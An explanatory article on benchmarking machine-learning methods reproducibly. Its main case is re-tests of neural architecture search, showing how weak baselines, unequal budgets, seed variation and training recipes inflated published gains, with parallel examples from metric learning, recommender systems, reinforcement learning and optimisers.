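# How to benchmark machine-learning methods rigorously and reproducibly, using the practices set out for neural architecture search

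## What neural architecture search is and how it is evaluated

Neural architecture search (NAS) is the automated search for a neural-network design that performs well on a given dataset. A neural network turns an input, such as a photograph, into an output, such as the label "cat", by passing numbers through many simple operations. The architecture specifies which operations the network uses and which feeds into which. The weights are the adjustable numbers inside the operations, and there are often millions of them. Training changes the weights step by step to reduce the network's errors, but it does not change the architecture. NAS automates the choice of architecture, which experts traditionally made by hand.

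Neural architecture search (NAS) dates back to the late 1980s, according to a survey by White, Safari and colleagues (2022), *Neural Architecture Search*. It became popular after Barret Zoph and Quoc Le published a search in 2017 that ran on 800 GPUs (graphics processors) for two weeks. More than 1,000 papers appeared in the two years before the survey. A typical paper proposes a new search and reports that it finds better networks than earlier searches or finds them faster. Checking such a result takes a long experiment with several stages, and a mistake at any stage can produce a false improvement. The same mistakes occur in other comparisons of machine-learning methods, but they are unusually easy to see in NAS.

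### The three parts of a search

The search space is the set of all architectures a search may return. Spaces in common use range from a few thousand architectures to more than 10^20. A small space of hand-picked good designs is easy to search but rarely yields anything surprising. Most popular spaces are built from cells, which are small graphs of operations. The search program designs only the cell, then stacks copies of it to make the full network.

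The search method determines which architectures to try next. Random search, the simplest method, draws many architectures at random, evaluates them and keeps the best. Evolutionary methods keep a population of architectures and make small changes to the better ones. Zoph and Le used reinforcement learning, training a second network to propose designs and rewarding it when they scored well.

The third part is evaluation, which is how each candidate is scored. The most direct method is to train the candidate and measure its error on validation data, which are examples kept out of training. This is slow. Two well-known searches from 2018 took 2,000 and 3,150 GPU days, where a GPU day is one processor running for a day. Stopping the training early saves time. Weight sharing saves much more by evaluating many architectures with one common set of trained weights. *Random Search and Reproducibility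 for Neural Architecture Search* (Li and Talwalkar, 2019) estimated that evaluating one architecture on one image dataset takes four GPU hours when each network is trained separately in full, 19 minutes with early stopping and 0.8 minutes with weight sharing. The faster methods also give noisier scores.

White and colleagues put the whole task in one line. Given a search space $A$, find

$$\min_{a \in A} L_{val}(w^*(a), a) \quad \text{where} \quad w^*(a) = \arg\min_w L_{train}(w, a)$$

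Here $L_{train}$ and $L_{val}$ are the errors on training and validation data. The goal is to find the weights that fit the training data best for each architecture $a$, then pick the architecture whose fitted weights have the lowest error on the validation data. The search must stay within a fixed budget of time or computation and use a fixed training recipe, which is everything about how a network trains except its architecture.

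### One experiment from start to finish

DARTS (Differentiable Architecture Search) is a weight-sharing method that many later papers reuse or compare against. Liu, Simonyan and Yang (2018) tested it on CIFAR-10, which has 60,000 small colour photographs in ten classes, including 10,000 in the test set.

The cell in DARTS (Differentiable Architecture Search) has two inputs, four intermediate nodes and one output. Each intermediate node takes input from two earlier nodes and applies one of seven operations to each, such as a 3×3 convolution (a small filter that slides over the image). The first intermediate node has one possible pair of inputs, the second has 3, the third 6 and the fourth 10. Each intermediate node also has 7 × 7 = 49 possible choices of operations, so there are 1 × 3 × 6 × 10 × 49^4, or about a billion, possible cells. The network uses two kinds of cell, a normal one and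 one that shrinks the image, so the search space contains about 10^18 architectures.

Nobody can train 10^18 networks. DARTS instead builds one search network in which every possible connection carries all the candidate operations at once, blended together. There are eight of them during the search, because the list then includes a "zero" operation that stands for no connection. Operation $o$ gets the share

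$$\frac{\exp(\alpha_o)}{\sum_{o'} \exp(\alpha_{o'})}$$

where each $\alpha$ is an adjustable number. All the $\alpha$ start at zero, so each operation begins with a share of one eighth. If one $\alpha$ climbs to 2 while the other seven stay at zero, its share rises to about 51%. Every architecture in the space sits somewhere inside this one network, and a given convolution on a given connection keeps the same weights whichever architecture uses it. This is how DARTS shares weights.

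Liu and colleagues split the training images in half. The program alternates between adjusting the weights to reduce the error on one half and adjusting the $\alpha$ values to reduce the error on the other. When they instead fitted the weights and $\alpha$ together on all the images, the resulting cell had a test error of 4.16%, worse than random search. After 50 epochs (passes through the data), the program keeps the two strongest incoming operations at each node and deletes the rest. It also discards the trained weights, leaving only a plan for a cell.

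Liu and colleagues ran this search four times with different seeds. A seed is the number that fixes a program's random choices, such as the starting weights and the order of the images, so another seed gives another run of the same experiment. To choose among the four resulting cells, they built a larger network from each one, trained it from scratch for 100 epochs and took the cell with the best validation result. Finally, they trained the chosen architecture from scratch ten times, for 600 epochs each time.

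| Stage | Network | Training | GPU days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search | 8 cells | 50 epochs, 4 seeds | 4 |
| Choice among the 4 winners | 20 cells | 100 epochs each | 1 |
| Final training | 20 cells | 600 epochs, 10 runs | 1.5 per run |

The reported test error is 2.76 ± 0.09%. Test error is the share of test images the network labels wrongly, so the average run got about 276 of the 10,000 wrong. The figure after the ± is the standard deviation over the ten runs. Liu and colleagues also ran a random search for comparison, which had a test error of 3.29 ± 0.15%, or about 53 more mistakes.

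They ran the same pipeline on Penn Treebank, a standard collection of English text on which a network learns to predict the next word. The score is perplexity, and lower is better. It is calculated by averaging the logarithms of the probabilities that the network gave to the words that actually came next, flipping the sign and taking the exponential. A network that gave every correct word a probability of 1/56 would have a perplexity of 56, as if it were guessing among 56 equally likely words. DARTS reached 55.7 and random search 59.4.

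### Where the comparison goes wrong

Run-to-run variation enters at every stage of this pipeline. The ± 0.09 covers only the variation among ten final training runs of the same cell. It leaves out how much the result would change if someone repeated the four searches and ended up with a different cell. The choice among the four winners is also unreliable. When Li and Talwalkar reran DARTS on CIFAR-10, the cell that ranked first of four after 100 epochs ranked last after 600. Each of those figures came from a single run, so noise may explain part of the change in ranking, but noise also makes a choice based on 100 epochs less reliable.

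Unequal search budgets also make methods hard to compare. Liu and colleagues report that the DARTS search took four GPU days, and note that this excludes choosing among the architectures found and training the final one. The four days cover four searches, whereas the half GPU day published for ENAS, an earlier weight-sharing method, covers one. Liu and colleagues therefore ran ENAS eight times, which also took four GPU days. They couldn't match budgets this way for methods that need far more compute. AmoebaNet-B, an architecture found by evolutionary search, has an error of 2.55%, lower than that of DARTS, but the search took 3,150 GPU days. A table with one row per method doesn't show what evolution would have found in four days, so it can't settle which search method is better.

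A weak baseline can make almost any method look good. The random search in the DARTS paper had a seemingly fair budget of four GPU days, the same as DARTS, which it used to train 24 architectures for four GPU hours each. But it trained every architecture for 100 epochs, including the poor ones. Li and Talwalkar used a version of random search that stops training poor candidates early, and it evaluated more than 700 architectures in nine GPU days. At four GPU hours each, it would have evaluated only 54 in that time. This stronger baseline closed part of the gap to DARTS.

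Liu and colleagues released fairly complete code, more than most researchers do, but they published no seeds, and their CIFAR-10 code gave different results on identical reruns. Li and Talwalkar also found no documentation of how they had tuned the final networks' hyperparameters (settings fixed before a run, such as the learning rate). Anyone who gets a worse result than the published one therefore can't tell which of these caused the difference.

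### Exact and broad reproducibility

Li and Talwalkar distinguish exact reproducibility, where rerunning the released material gives the reported numbers, from broad reproducibility, where the conclusion holds when someone repeats the experiment with new random choices. Exact reproducibility requires a paper to supply the code for the search and the final training, a record of any hyperparameter tuning, and the seeds. The code must also behave identically each time it runs with the same seed. Broad reproducibility doesn't require the seeds. They reviewed 12 papers that had introduced NAS methods at three leading conferences since 2018. Six had released search code and none had released seeds, so none was exactly reproducible.

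A result can be exactly reproducible and still change with new random seeds. "Random Search and Reproducibility for Neural Architecture Search" tested a simple method, random search with weight sharing, and released everything needed to rerun it. On Penn Treebank the method reached a perplexity of 55.5, slightly better than DARTS, and a rerun reproduced that result exactly. With new seeds it reached 56.5, slightly worse than the paper's early-stopping random search at 56.4. Nobody could rerun DARTS exactly, but a fresh run came close to the published results, with 55.9 against 55.7 on Penn Treebank and 2.78 ± 0.12% error against 2.76 ± 0.09% on CIFAR-10. This agreement is encouraging but not conclusive, because there was only one repeat per dataset, and on CIFAR-10 the four winning architectures were trained for 600 epochs instead of 100 before the final choice.

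Broad reproducibility is the kind that matters when choosing a method. Exact reproducibility mostly helps explain why a repeat failed, because it lets researchers start from a known result and change one thing at a time.

### The practices and the checklist

Marius Lindauer and Frank Hutter, who work on automated machine learning, posted a preprint later in 2019 with advice on avoiding these problems. The journal version, *Best Practices for Scientific Research on Neural Architecture Search* (Lindauer and Hutter, 2020), lists 14 practices: three on releasing code, eight on comparing methods and three on reporting details. The practices on comparing methods deal mainly with variation, budgets and baselines, and the others with what authors leave out. By then, several re-tests had found that published gains shrank or vanished under equal conditions.

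They also turned the advice into a checklist for authors and reviewers. In their blog post of the same title, they write that they modelled it on a general reproducibility checklist for machine learning by Joelle Pineau, a reinforcement-learning researcher. Version 1.0.1, which Lindauer and Hutter (2021) published as *The NAS Best Practices Checklist*, has 16 boxes, because the advice on releasing code is split into five. Lindauer and Hutter wrote that full compliance would not always be feasible, and asked the field to work towards it gradually.

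### Searches in which a language model writes the candidates

LLM program search, also known as code evolution, is a newer kind of search with the same structure. A large language model (LLM) writes candidate programs, a computer runs and scores them, and the model then revises the better ones. An early example is FunSearch, a Google DeepMind system that Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues (2023) described in *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models*. The user supplies a scoring function and a program skeleton with one part left open. FunSearch puts two earlier versions of that part into a prompt, ordered by score, and the model writes the next one. In the published results, this step was repeated about a million times. The search space is the set of programs that fit the skeleton, the scoring function does the evaluation, and the search method is the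 model together with the rule for picking which versions it sees. Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaEvolve*, applied the approach to open scientific problems and to computing infrastructure. Evaluations of these systems have some of the same problems as NAS evaluations. Gideoni, Risi and Gal (2026), in *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution*, note that developers typically don't compare the systems with simpler alternatives. Xu, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Is Evolution Worth Its Tokens?*, found budgets stated in generations, hours or dollars, which leaves no common unit for a comparison. The two kinds of search can also be combined. Jeong, Kim and Kim (2026), in *Agentic Neural Architecture Search*, had a language model write a network and mark the parts that could be swapped, then ran an ordinary NAS method over the combinations.

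## How published gains fared when they were tested again

The NAS re-tests of 2019 compared published methods with two random baselines. Random search keeps the best of many random architectures, while random sampling draws one architecture and returns it. A method that loses to random search is inefficient, and one that can't beat random sampling has gained nothing from searching, because an arbitrary architecture from the same space would have done as well.

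### Random search with a proper budget

Li and Talwalkar compared DARTS with an early-stopping random search on CIFAR-10, and also ran that random search on Penn Treebank. There it evaluated more than 300 architectures in two GPU days, while the random search in the DARTS paper had evaluated eight. The table also shows their rerun of DARTS and a second kind of random search, which uses weight sharing.

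| Method | CIFAR-10 test error | GPU days | Penn Treebank perplexity | GPU days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random search in the DARTS paper | 3.29 ± 0.15% | 4 | 59.4 | 2 |
| Random search with early stopping | 3.03 ± 0.13% | 9 | 56.4 | 2 |
| Random search with weight sharing | 2.85 ± 0.08% | 9.7 | 55.5 | 1.25 |
| DARTS, published | 2.76 ± 0.09% | 5 | 55.7 | 2 |
| DARTS, rerun | 2.78 ± 0.12% | 10 | 55.9 | 2 |

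In the DARTS paper, DARTS led random search by 0.53 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and by 3.7 points of perplexity on Penn Treebank. Against random search with early stopping, those leads fall to 0.27 and 0.7. So about half of the lead on images and four fifths of the lead on text came from the weakness of the baseline. DARTS still won both comparisons. On CIFAR-10 the budgets match only if one counts the rerun of DARTS, which cost ten GPU days because Li and Talwalkar trained the four finalists for longer. Published DARTS needed five. (Their introduction gives 2.85% for early stopping, but that is the best of ten final training runs. The mean is 3.03%.)

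Random search with weight sharing is the more revealing baseline. For each batch of training data, the program draws an architecture at random and updates only the shared weights that this architecture uses. It then uses the shared weights to score new random architectures, 2,000 on Penn Treebank and 5,000 on CIFAR-10, and keeps the best. As with DARTS, Li and Talwalkar ran four searches and trained the four winners separately before choosing one. DARTS adjusts its α values to learn which architectures to prefer, while random search learns no such preference. Yet random search came within about one standard deviation of DARTS on CIFAR-10 and did slightly better on Penn Treebank. The learned α values therefore seem to add little, at least in this search space.

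That conclusion should be discounted somewhat, because Li and Talwalkar tuned their method until it matched DARTS. With the settings DARTS used, random search with weight sharing had an average error of 3.45% over four trials on CIFAR-10, against 2.94% for their rerun of DARTS. They then changed the length of the search, the size of the search network and other settings in steps. They also compared the settings by error on the test images, which makes the winner's error look slightly lower than it is. After five more runs of the whole procedure, the average error rose from 2.85% to 2.92%. On Penn Treebank, the method matched DARTS before any tuning.

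ENAS, the earlier weight-sharing method, had a published perplexity of 56.3 on Penn Treebank. Li and Talwalkar could not reach that figure with the architecture and code that the ENAS developers had released, and Liu and colleagues got 58.6 when they trained that architecture with the DARTS code.

The survey *Weight-Sharing Neural Architecture Search* (2020) cites evidence that random search is less efficient than heuristic or weight-sharing search, and notes that researchers widely use it as a baseline, for example to gauge how hard a search space is. This evidence is compatible with the finding that DARTS beat random search with early stopping by less than people had thought.

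### Eight methods against the average architecture

Comparing the accuracies in different NAS papers is nearly useless, because each method comes with its own search space and its own training recipe. Yang, Esperança and Carlucci (2019), in *NAS Evaluation Is Frustratingly Hard*, proposed a way around this. They drew random architectures from each method's own space, trained them with that method's own recipe, and measured how far the method improved on them:

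$$RI = 100 \times \frac{Acc_m - Acc_r}{Acc_r}$$

$Acc_m$ is the average accuracy of the architectures the method found, and $Acc_r$ is that of the random ones. A good search space or training recipe raises both, so the relative improvement, RI, mostly reflects the search method. For example, 214 random architectures from the DARTS space had an average accuracy of 97.03% on CIFAR-10. A method that averaged 97.34% in the same space would have an RI of 100 × 0.31 / 97.03 = 0.32, and its architectures would correctly label an average of 31 more of the 10,000 test images.

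Yang and colleagues applied the measure to eight methods on five image datasets: CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 (similar photographs in 100 classes), Sport8, MIT67 (scenes) and Flowers102. For each method and dataset, they ran the search eight times with different seeds, drew eight random architectures, and trained all sixteen architectures in the same way. The table gives the relative improvement in percent.

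| Dataset | DARTS | PDARTS | NSGANET | ENAS | CNAS | MANAS | StacNAS | NAO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.32 | 0.52 | −0.48 | 0.01 | 0.74 | 0.18 | 0.43 | 0.44 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.23 | 1.20 | 1.37 | −3.44 | −0.89 | −0.20 | 2.87 | −0.01 |
| Sport8 | −0.13 | 0.51 | 0.43 | 0.67 | −1.06 | 0.33 | 0.38 | −2.05 |
| MIT67 | 0.10 | 1.19 | 2.00 | 0.13 | −0.66 | 1.48 | 0.05 | −1.53 |
| Flowers102 | 0.25 | 0.20 | 1.47 | 0.47 | −2.48 | 0.70 | −0.16 | −0.13 |

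In 13 of the 40 cases, the search returned worse architectures than random sampling did. In another 15 or so, it improved on random sampling by less than half a percent. The average improvement over all 40 cases was 0.14%. PDARTS was the only method that improved on random sampling on every dataset.

Only one of the eight results on CIFAR-10 is negative, compared with twelve of the 32 on the other datasets. Yang and colleagues suggest that this is because the methods' developers had tuned their hyperparameters on CIFAR-10, and the re-test kept those settings unchanged. If so, the table partly measures how well the settings transfer to other datasets. That matters to someone who wants to use NAS on a new dataset, but a developer might fairly reply that a little retuning would have improved the results.

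Some of the small values could also be noise. Accuracies in the DARTS space have a standard deviation of 0.23 points on CIFAR-10. If other spaces are similar, the difference between two averages of eight architectures has a standard error of about 0.12 points. ENAS at 0.01 and MANAS at 0.18 are then indistinguishable from zero, while CNAS at 0.74 is not.

Because the measure divides by accuracy, gains look tiny when accuracy is high. Going from 97.03% to 97.34% is a relative improvement of 0.32%, but it removes about a tenth of the remaining errors. A reader should look at both figures before deciding that a gain is negligible.

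### Why the searches did little better than chance

If random architectures do as well as searched ones, either nearly all architectures in the space are good or the search fails to find the better ones. Yu, Sciuto and colleagues (2019) tried to find out which in *Evaluating the Search Phase of Neural Architecture Search*. They first ran DARTS, ENAS (which proposes architectures by reinforcement learning) and NAO (which uses a model to predict an architecture's performance) ten times each with different seeds. They drew ten architectures at random for comparison and gave every architecture the same final training.

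| Method | Penn Treebank perplexity (validation) | CIFAR-10 accuracy | p-value, Penn Treebank | p-value, CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random sampling | 60.13 ± 0.65 | 96.44 ± 0.19% | – | – |
| ENAS | 59.88 ± 1.92 | 96.79 ± 0.11% | 0.73 | 0.01 |
| DARTS | 60.61 ± 2.54 | 96.62 ± 0.23% | 0.62 | 0.20 |
| NAO | 61.99 ± 1.95 | 96.86 ± 0.17% | 0.02 | 0.00 |

The p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the method were really equal to random sampling. (The perplexities come from validation data and a shorter final training than Liu and colleagues used, so they don't compare directly with the 55.7 published for DARTS.)

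Yu and colleagues concluded that none of the three methods significantly outperforms random sampling. That is right for Penn Treebank, where the only significant difference was that NAO did worse, but too strong for CIFAR-10, where ENAS and NAO significantly beat random sampling by the paper's own test, though only by 0.35 and 0.42 points. A fourth method, BayesNAS, scored about half a point below random sampling.

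To separate the two explanations, they tested the methods on spaces where they knew the true ranking. For text, they built a space of 32 cells and trained every cell ten times, which took around 5,000 GPU hours. None of the methods found the best cell, and DARTS never found one of the top five. For images, they used NASBench-101, which stores the results of 423,624 architectures. The best architecture there has an accuracy of 95.06%. The best one that any method found in ten runs was NAO's, which had an accuracy of 93.33% and ranked 19,552nd.

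NAO's rank of 19,552nd out of 423,624 architectures is in the top 5%, but the best of ten random draws would do nearly as well. Each random draw has a probability of 1 − 19,552/423,624, or about 0.954, of ranking lower than NAO. The probability that all ten rank lower is 0.954 to the tenth power, so NAO had about a 62% chance of beating the best of them. By the same calculation, DARTS had a 24% chance and ENAS 7%.

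These results also show a weakness in comparing methods with the average architecture. The average accuracy in this space is only 90.93%, with a very wide spread, so some architectures must be very poor. ENAS averaged 91.83%, which would be a respectable 1.0% relative improvement over random sampling as Yang and colleagues define it. Yet ten random draws would almost always contain an architecture better than any that ENAS found. Because the average is a low bar, the 13 negative values above look worse.

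Yu and colleagues traced the failure largely to weight sharing. They ranked architectures by their accuracy with shared weights and again by their accuracy when trained separately, then compared the two rankings using Kendall's tau. Tau is the share of pairs that both rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders, so it is 1 for identical rankings and around 0 for unrelated ones. The average tau was −0.004 in the small text space and 0.195 in the image space, where the shared-weight ranking had about 60% of pairs in the right order, compared with the 50% expected by chance. Smaller image spaces, in which fewer architectures share each weight, gave better rankings, with a tau of up to 0.441.

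They then removed weight sharing from ENAS and NAO and let the methods learn from the stored accuracies. ENAS's average accuracy rose from 91.83% to 93.54%, and its chance of beating ten random draws rose from 7% to 90%. NAO's chance rose from 62% to 92%. So both search methods can learn something useful when the scores are sound. But without a table of stored results, somebody has to train every candidate, and weight sharing became popular because that takes so much computation.

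By contrast, Bender and colleagues reported in 2018 that accuracies with and without shared weights agreed strongly on CIFAR-10. Yu and colleagues point out that this earlier work trained the shared weights differently, dropping random paths through the network, and estimated the agreement from a small sample of architectures. The good results of Li and Talwalkar's random search with weight sharing also seem inconsistent with a tau of 0.2. A plausible explanation is that a weak signal still helps when a program uses it to pick one architecture out of thousands, and that training the four finalists separately then eliminates the worst choices.

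### Similar results in other fields

Re-tests in other parts of machine learning, some of them older, had similar outcomes. One of the earliest also involved NAS. *On the State of the Art of Evaluation in Neural Language Models* (Melis, Dyer and Blunsom, 2017) compared three networks for predicting the next word: the cell that Zoph and Le had found by search, a newer human design called the recurrent highway network, and the LSTM, a standard design from 1997. All three had the same number of parameters (adjustable weights), and the same automatic tuner chose their hyperparameters.

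On Penn Treebank, with about 24 million parameters, the published perplexities were 64.0 for the searched cell, 65.4 for the highway network and 78.4 for an LSTM from 2014. A later, better-regularised LSTM with 28 million parameters had reached 69.0. After tuning, the LSTM moved from last to first with 58.3, ahead of the searched cell at 59.7 and the highway network at 62.2. Melis and colleagues estimated that a gap of 1.0 is robust to random variation, so the LSTM's lead of 1.4 over the searched cell is real but narrow. The winning LSTM had four layers and the searched cell had one. With one layer each, they effectively tied at 59.5 and 59.7. Melis and colleagues could not rule out that their setup favoured LSTMs, but thought it more likely that the highway network's developers had already tuned it well, which left less room for improvement. Language modelling has since moved to transformers,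 so the ranking is now only of historical interest.

In metric learning, the gap between claims and re-test was much larger. Metric learning trains a network to place similar images close together, for example to find photographs of the same kind of bird. Researchers compete mostly on the loss function, the formula for the error that training reduces. Papers reported improvements of more than 100% over the contrastive loss, which dates from 2006. *A Metric Learning Reality Check* (Musgrave, Belongie and Lim, 2020) tested 13 loss functions on three datasets, including one both with and without a special rule for picking training examples. Each method got the same network, 50 rounds of automatic tuning and ten final runs.

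On the bird dataset, the contrastive loss placed an image of the same species nearest to 68.1% of the images, and no newer loss did better. The best newer loss scored 85.5% against the contrastive loss's 81.8% on cars, and 76.2% against 73.1% on online products, relative gains of 4.6% and 4.2%. Newer losses therefore brought some progress, but far less than a doubling of accuracy.

Musgrave and colleagues identified where much of the difference had come from. Many papers had copied low scores for the contrastive and triplet losses, apparently from a 2016 paper whose implementation used only a small fraction of the available image pairs. One widely cited paper compared results from a newer network, ResNet50, with those of methods built on the older GoogleNet. Before any metric learning, ResNet50 already scored 48.7% on the bird dataset, while GoogleNet scored 41.1%. Most papers had also tuned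 on the test set.

Recommender systems, which suggest products or articles to users, have a similar history. Ferrari Dacrema, Cremonesi and Jannach (2019), in *Are We Really Making Much Progress?*, went through four conference series from 2015 to 2018 and found 18 papers that proposed a neural network for the task. When code or data were missing, they wrote to the developers and waited 30 days. They could reproduce seven of the 18. Simple methods often outperformed six of those seven, and the seventh didn't consistently beat a well-tuned linear model.

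Collaborative Memory Networks, a neural recommendation method, lost to simpler methods on two datasets. On CiteULike, a dataset of scientific articles, it had a hit rate of 0.807, meaning that for 80.7% of users the one item held back for testing appeared among the top five suggestions. A nearest-neighbour method, which recommends what similar users liked, had 0.821. On Epinions, the neural method had 0.420, while recommending the most popular items to everybody had 0.543. In a larger follow-up, *A Troubling Analysis of Reproducibility and Progress in Recommender Systems Research*, Ferrari Dacrema, Boglio and colleagues (2019) found that simple methods could outperform 11 of 12 reproducible neural ones.

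In reinforcement learning, where a program learns by trial and error from rewards, the main difficulty was telling whether any gain existed. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters*, Henderson, Islam and colleagues (2017) trained one algorithm, TRPO, ten times to make a simulated robot run, changing only the random seed. They split the runs into two groups of five and averaged each group. The groups differed significantly on a standard test (t = −9.09, p = 0.0016), even though the algorithm was the same. Ten runs can be split into two groups of five in 126 ways, so this one split shows that such a false difference can occur, but not how often. Still, papers of the time commonly averaged five runs or fewer.

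Henderson and colleagues also compared three published implementations of TRPO on the same robot with the same network size, and the average scores were 1,939, 834 and 205. A researcher who used the third as a baseline could have reported a large improvement just by reimplementing the same algorithm. Readers of an old comparison therefore need to know which code the baseline used as well as which algorithm.

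### Optimisers for language models, 2025 and 2026

Work on optimisers suggests that researchers only partly fixed these problems after 2020. An optimiser is the rule that turns a network's errors into changes to its weights. AdamW has long been the standard optimiser for training language models, and many papers have proposed replacements that supposedly train a model 1.4 to 2 times as fast.

Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, compared AdamW with ten alternatives on models of 130 million to 1.2 billion parameters. They tuned each optimiser separately in six settings with models of up to about 0.5 billion parameters, changing one hyperparameter at a time until no change helped. Measured by how much text a model needed to reach a given error, no alternative was more than 1.4 times as fast as the tuned AdamW. For the largest model,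 trained on eight times the usual amount of text for its size, the advantage shrank to about 1.1 times.

Much of the speedup that disappeared on retesting had come from a poorly tuned baseline. Several papers had tested AdamW with settings taken from GPT-3, a 2020 language model. Wen and colleagues found that changing just the learning rate in that recipe could make AdamW up to twice as fast on a model of 100 million parameters. A new optimiser only as good as AdamW could therefore have appeared twice as fast if its developers tuned it but not AdamW. Giving both optimisers the same settings would also have been unfair. Lion, for example, worked best with a weight decay (a pull of the weights towards zero) of about 0.6, and AdamW with about 0.1.

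The remaining speedup of 1.1 is still useful, because it means that AdamW needs 10% more text to reach the same result, and pretraining is the most expensive part of building a large model. The figure for the largest model is the least certain, because Wen and colleagues extrapolated its hyperparameters from smaller models instead of tuning them directly.

*When Does Muon Actually Win?* (Akhtar, Nounou and colleagues, October 2026) was a smaller re-test that compared AdamW with a single rival, Muon, which reshapes each update to a weight matrix so that no direction dominates. The researchers gave each method 23 tuning candidates, trained both from the same starting weights with five seeds, and did not look at the test data until they had fixed everything else. They used two small language models, of 17.7 and 33.6 million parameters, and a small image network on two versions of CIFAR-100.

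When Muon and AdamW were given the same amount of data, Muon had the lower test error in all 20 pairs of runs. When they were given the same amount of time, Muon still won on images, but AdamW won on language, with an average validation loss 7.0% lower on the smaller model and 3.4% lower on the larger. Each Muon step takes longer. On the smaller language model, Muon processed only 38% as much data per second, so it had done about 1,900 steps by the time AdamW finished its 5,000. Muon's advantage per step was too small to make up for this.

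Akhtar and colleagues warn against applying their result to large models. They used a basic implementation of Muon on a single GPU, and Wen and colleagues cite work that cut the extra time per step to under 10%. Training with Muon gets more from each piece of data, but whether it is faster depends on the model, the code and the hardware.

Wen and colleagues wrote that fair tuning is still the exception in research on optimisers. But re-tests now come sooner and control for more factors. Akhtar and colleagues reported the amounts of data, time and tuning separately, which none of the NAS re-tests of 2019 did. Gideoni and colleagues published a comparison of LLM program search with simple baselines within a year or so of AlphaEvolve.

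### How far to trust a re-test

The designers of a re-test can also treat methods unequally without meaning to. Usually the risk is that they tune the baseline carefully but not the published method, the reverse of the original problem. Ferrari Dacrema and colleagues tried 35 settings of every simple method on every dataset, but ran the neural methods with the settings from the original papers. They argued that this was appropriate because they used the same data and code as the developers. This is reasonable, since the developers had a strong incentive to tune well, but Ferrari Dacrema and colleagues left checking those settings for later work.

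Giving every method the same settings can also distort the result. Musgrave and colleagues trained all their loss functions with batches of 32 images, and one of them, FastAP, did much worse than the others. With batches of 256 on the bird dataset, it caught up.

Yang and colleagues re-tested only methods that had code available and a search that took less than four GPU days, and six of their eight methods were variants of DARTS that use weight sharing. The re-tests therefore provide little evidence about the searches of 2018 that trained thousands of networks separately. Given what happened to ENAS and NAO when Yu and colleagues removed weight sharing, those searches may well have been better than random sampling. The recommender study has the same gap. We don't know how the 11 papers that Ferrari Dacrema and colleagues could not reproduce would have fared, though missing code is hardly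 a reason to believe their results.

Two careful re-tests can also disagree. Wen and colleagues and Semenov and colleagues compared optimisers at the same time. Semenov's group ranked two variants of AdamW above Muon, while Wen's group found Muon clearly faster than one of those variants. Wen's group put most of the disagreement down to batch size. Semenov's group did its most thorough tuning with batches of at most 0.1 million tokens (pieces of text), and Wen's group never went below 0.4 million. The AdamW variants average out noise, which helps most when batches are small. Each group probably chose sizes that suited its hardware, and someone picking an optimiser should start with the re-test whose batch size is closer to their own.

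## Hold the data, search space and training recipe fixed

A table of accuracies copied from different NAS papers shows which combination of search space, training recipe and search method scored highest, but not how the search methods rank.

Copied numbers are unreliable even for a single network. Jeong and colleagues list test errors of 85.77%, 76.32% and 71.65% from three separate trainings of WideResNet-16-4, a standard hand-designed network, on Spherical, a dataset of photographs projected onto a sphere. A new method with an error of 74% would look better than this network against the first two results and worse against the third.

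A table of results copied from other papers can support little more than a rough comparison. Jeong and colleagues took nearly all their baselines from earlier papers and list the differing protocols as a limitation. They also compared their system, AgentNAS, with three other searches that use language models, with accuracies on CIFAR-100 from 74.17% to 84.50%, and called the result "rough positioning only".

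### What a NAS benchmark fixes

Lindauer and Hutter's *Best Practices for Scientific Research on Neural Architecture Search* recommends comparing methods on the same NAS benchmark, not merely on the same dataset. It defines a NAS benchmark as a dataset with a fixed training-test split, a search space, and available runnable code with preset hyperparameters for training the architectures.

The main example is DARTS on CIFAR-10, with the dataset's standard split, the DARTS search space and the public code for final training. That code fixes details such as a batch size of 96 and a learning rate that falls from 0.025 to zero. Someone with a new search method can run it in this space, train the cells it finds with the unchanged code and compare the result directly with that of DARTS. However, the repository lacks the hyperparameters for the 100-epoch runs that choose among the cells found in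 four searches.

The definition leaves out the validation set because methods need different amounts of validation data. DARTS needs half the training images to adjust its α values, while another method may need only a few thousand to compare finished candidates. Each method therefore takes its own validation images from the training set. The test images are only for the final score.

An identical training recipe doesn't make a comparison fair if the search uses the test data. *Consensus-gated Multi-Agent Neural Architecture Search for Seismic Fault Segmentation* (2026) describes a search for networks that find geological faults in seismic scans. Every candidate and baseline used the same optimiser, learning rate and loss. But the search scored its candidates on the full test volume and used those scores to decide which changes to keep, which gave the winning network an advantage over the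 baselines.

### How much the recipe matters

Yang and colleagues noticed that the random baselines of different NAS methods differed from one another by much more than any method differed from its own baseline. They suspected that the training recipes caused this, so they trained eight random architectures from the DARTS space on CIFAR-10 under ten recipes.

The plainest recipe was 600 epochs with no extras. The most elaborate one used all of the following:

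- auxiliary towers, which are extra outputs partway through the network that give the early layers a more direct training signal
- DropPath, which switches off random paths through the network during training
- Cutout, which blanks out a square of each training image
- AutoAugment, which applies a learned set of image distortions
- 1,500 epochs instead of 600
- 50 channels instead of 36 in the first layers, which makes the whole network wider

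Accuracy differed by over 3 percentage points between the plainest and the most elaborate training recipe. The largest gain that any of the eight search methods made over random sampling on CIFAR-10 was 0.69 points. Under the best recipe, the best of the eight random architectures reached 98.15% accuracy without any search, only 0.25 points below the best published result at the time. ResNet-50, a hand-designed network, responded similarly to the recipes.

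Comparing 3 points with 0.69 slightly understates the effect of architecture, because the first figure is the gap between two extreme recipes and the second is a gain over the average architecture. The extra channels also change the network as well as its training. A better measure of architecture's effect is the gap between the best and worst networks in the space. Yang and colleagues trained the 214 random DARTS architectures with a single recipe that included Cutout, DropPath and auxiliary towers. Accuracies averaged 97.03 ± 0.23% and ranged from 96.18% to 97.56%. That 1.38-point range is still less than half the effect of the recipe.

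A search method has little room to improve on random sampling in this space. One that always returned the best of the 214 architectures would beat random sampling by 0.53 points, or 53 test images. The full space surely contains better architectures, but probably not much better ones. If two papers use training recipes that differ by half a point in accuracy, the recipe alone can cancel an advantage of that size or create one.

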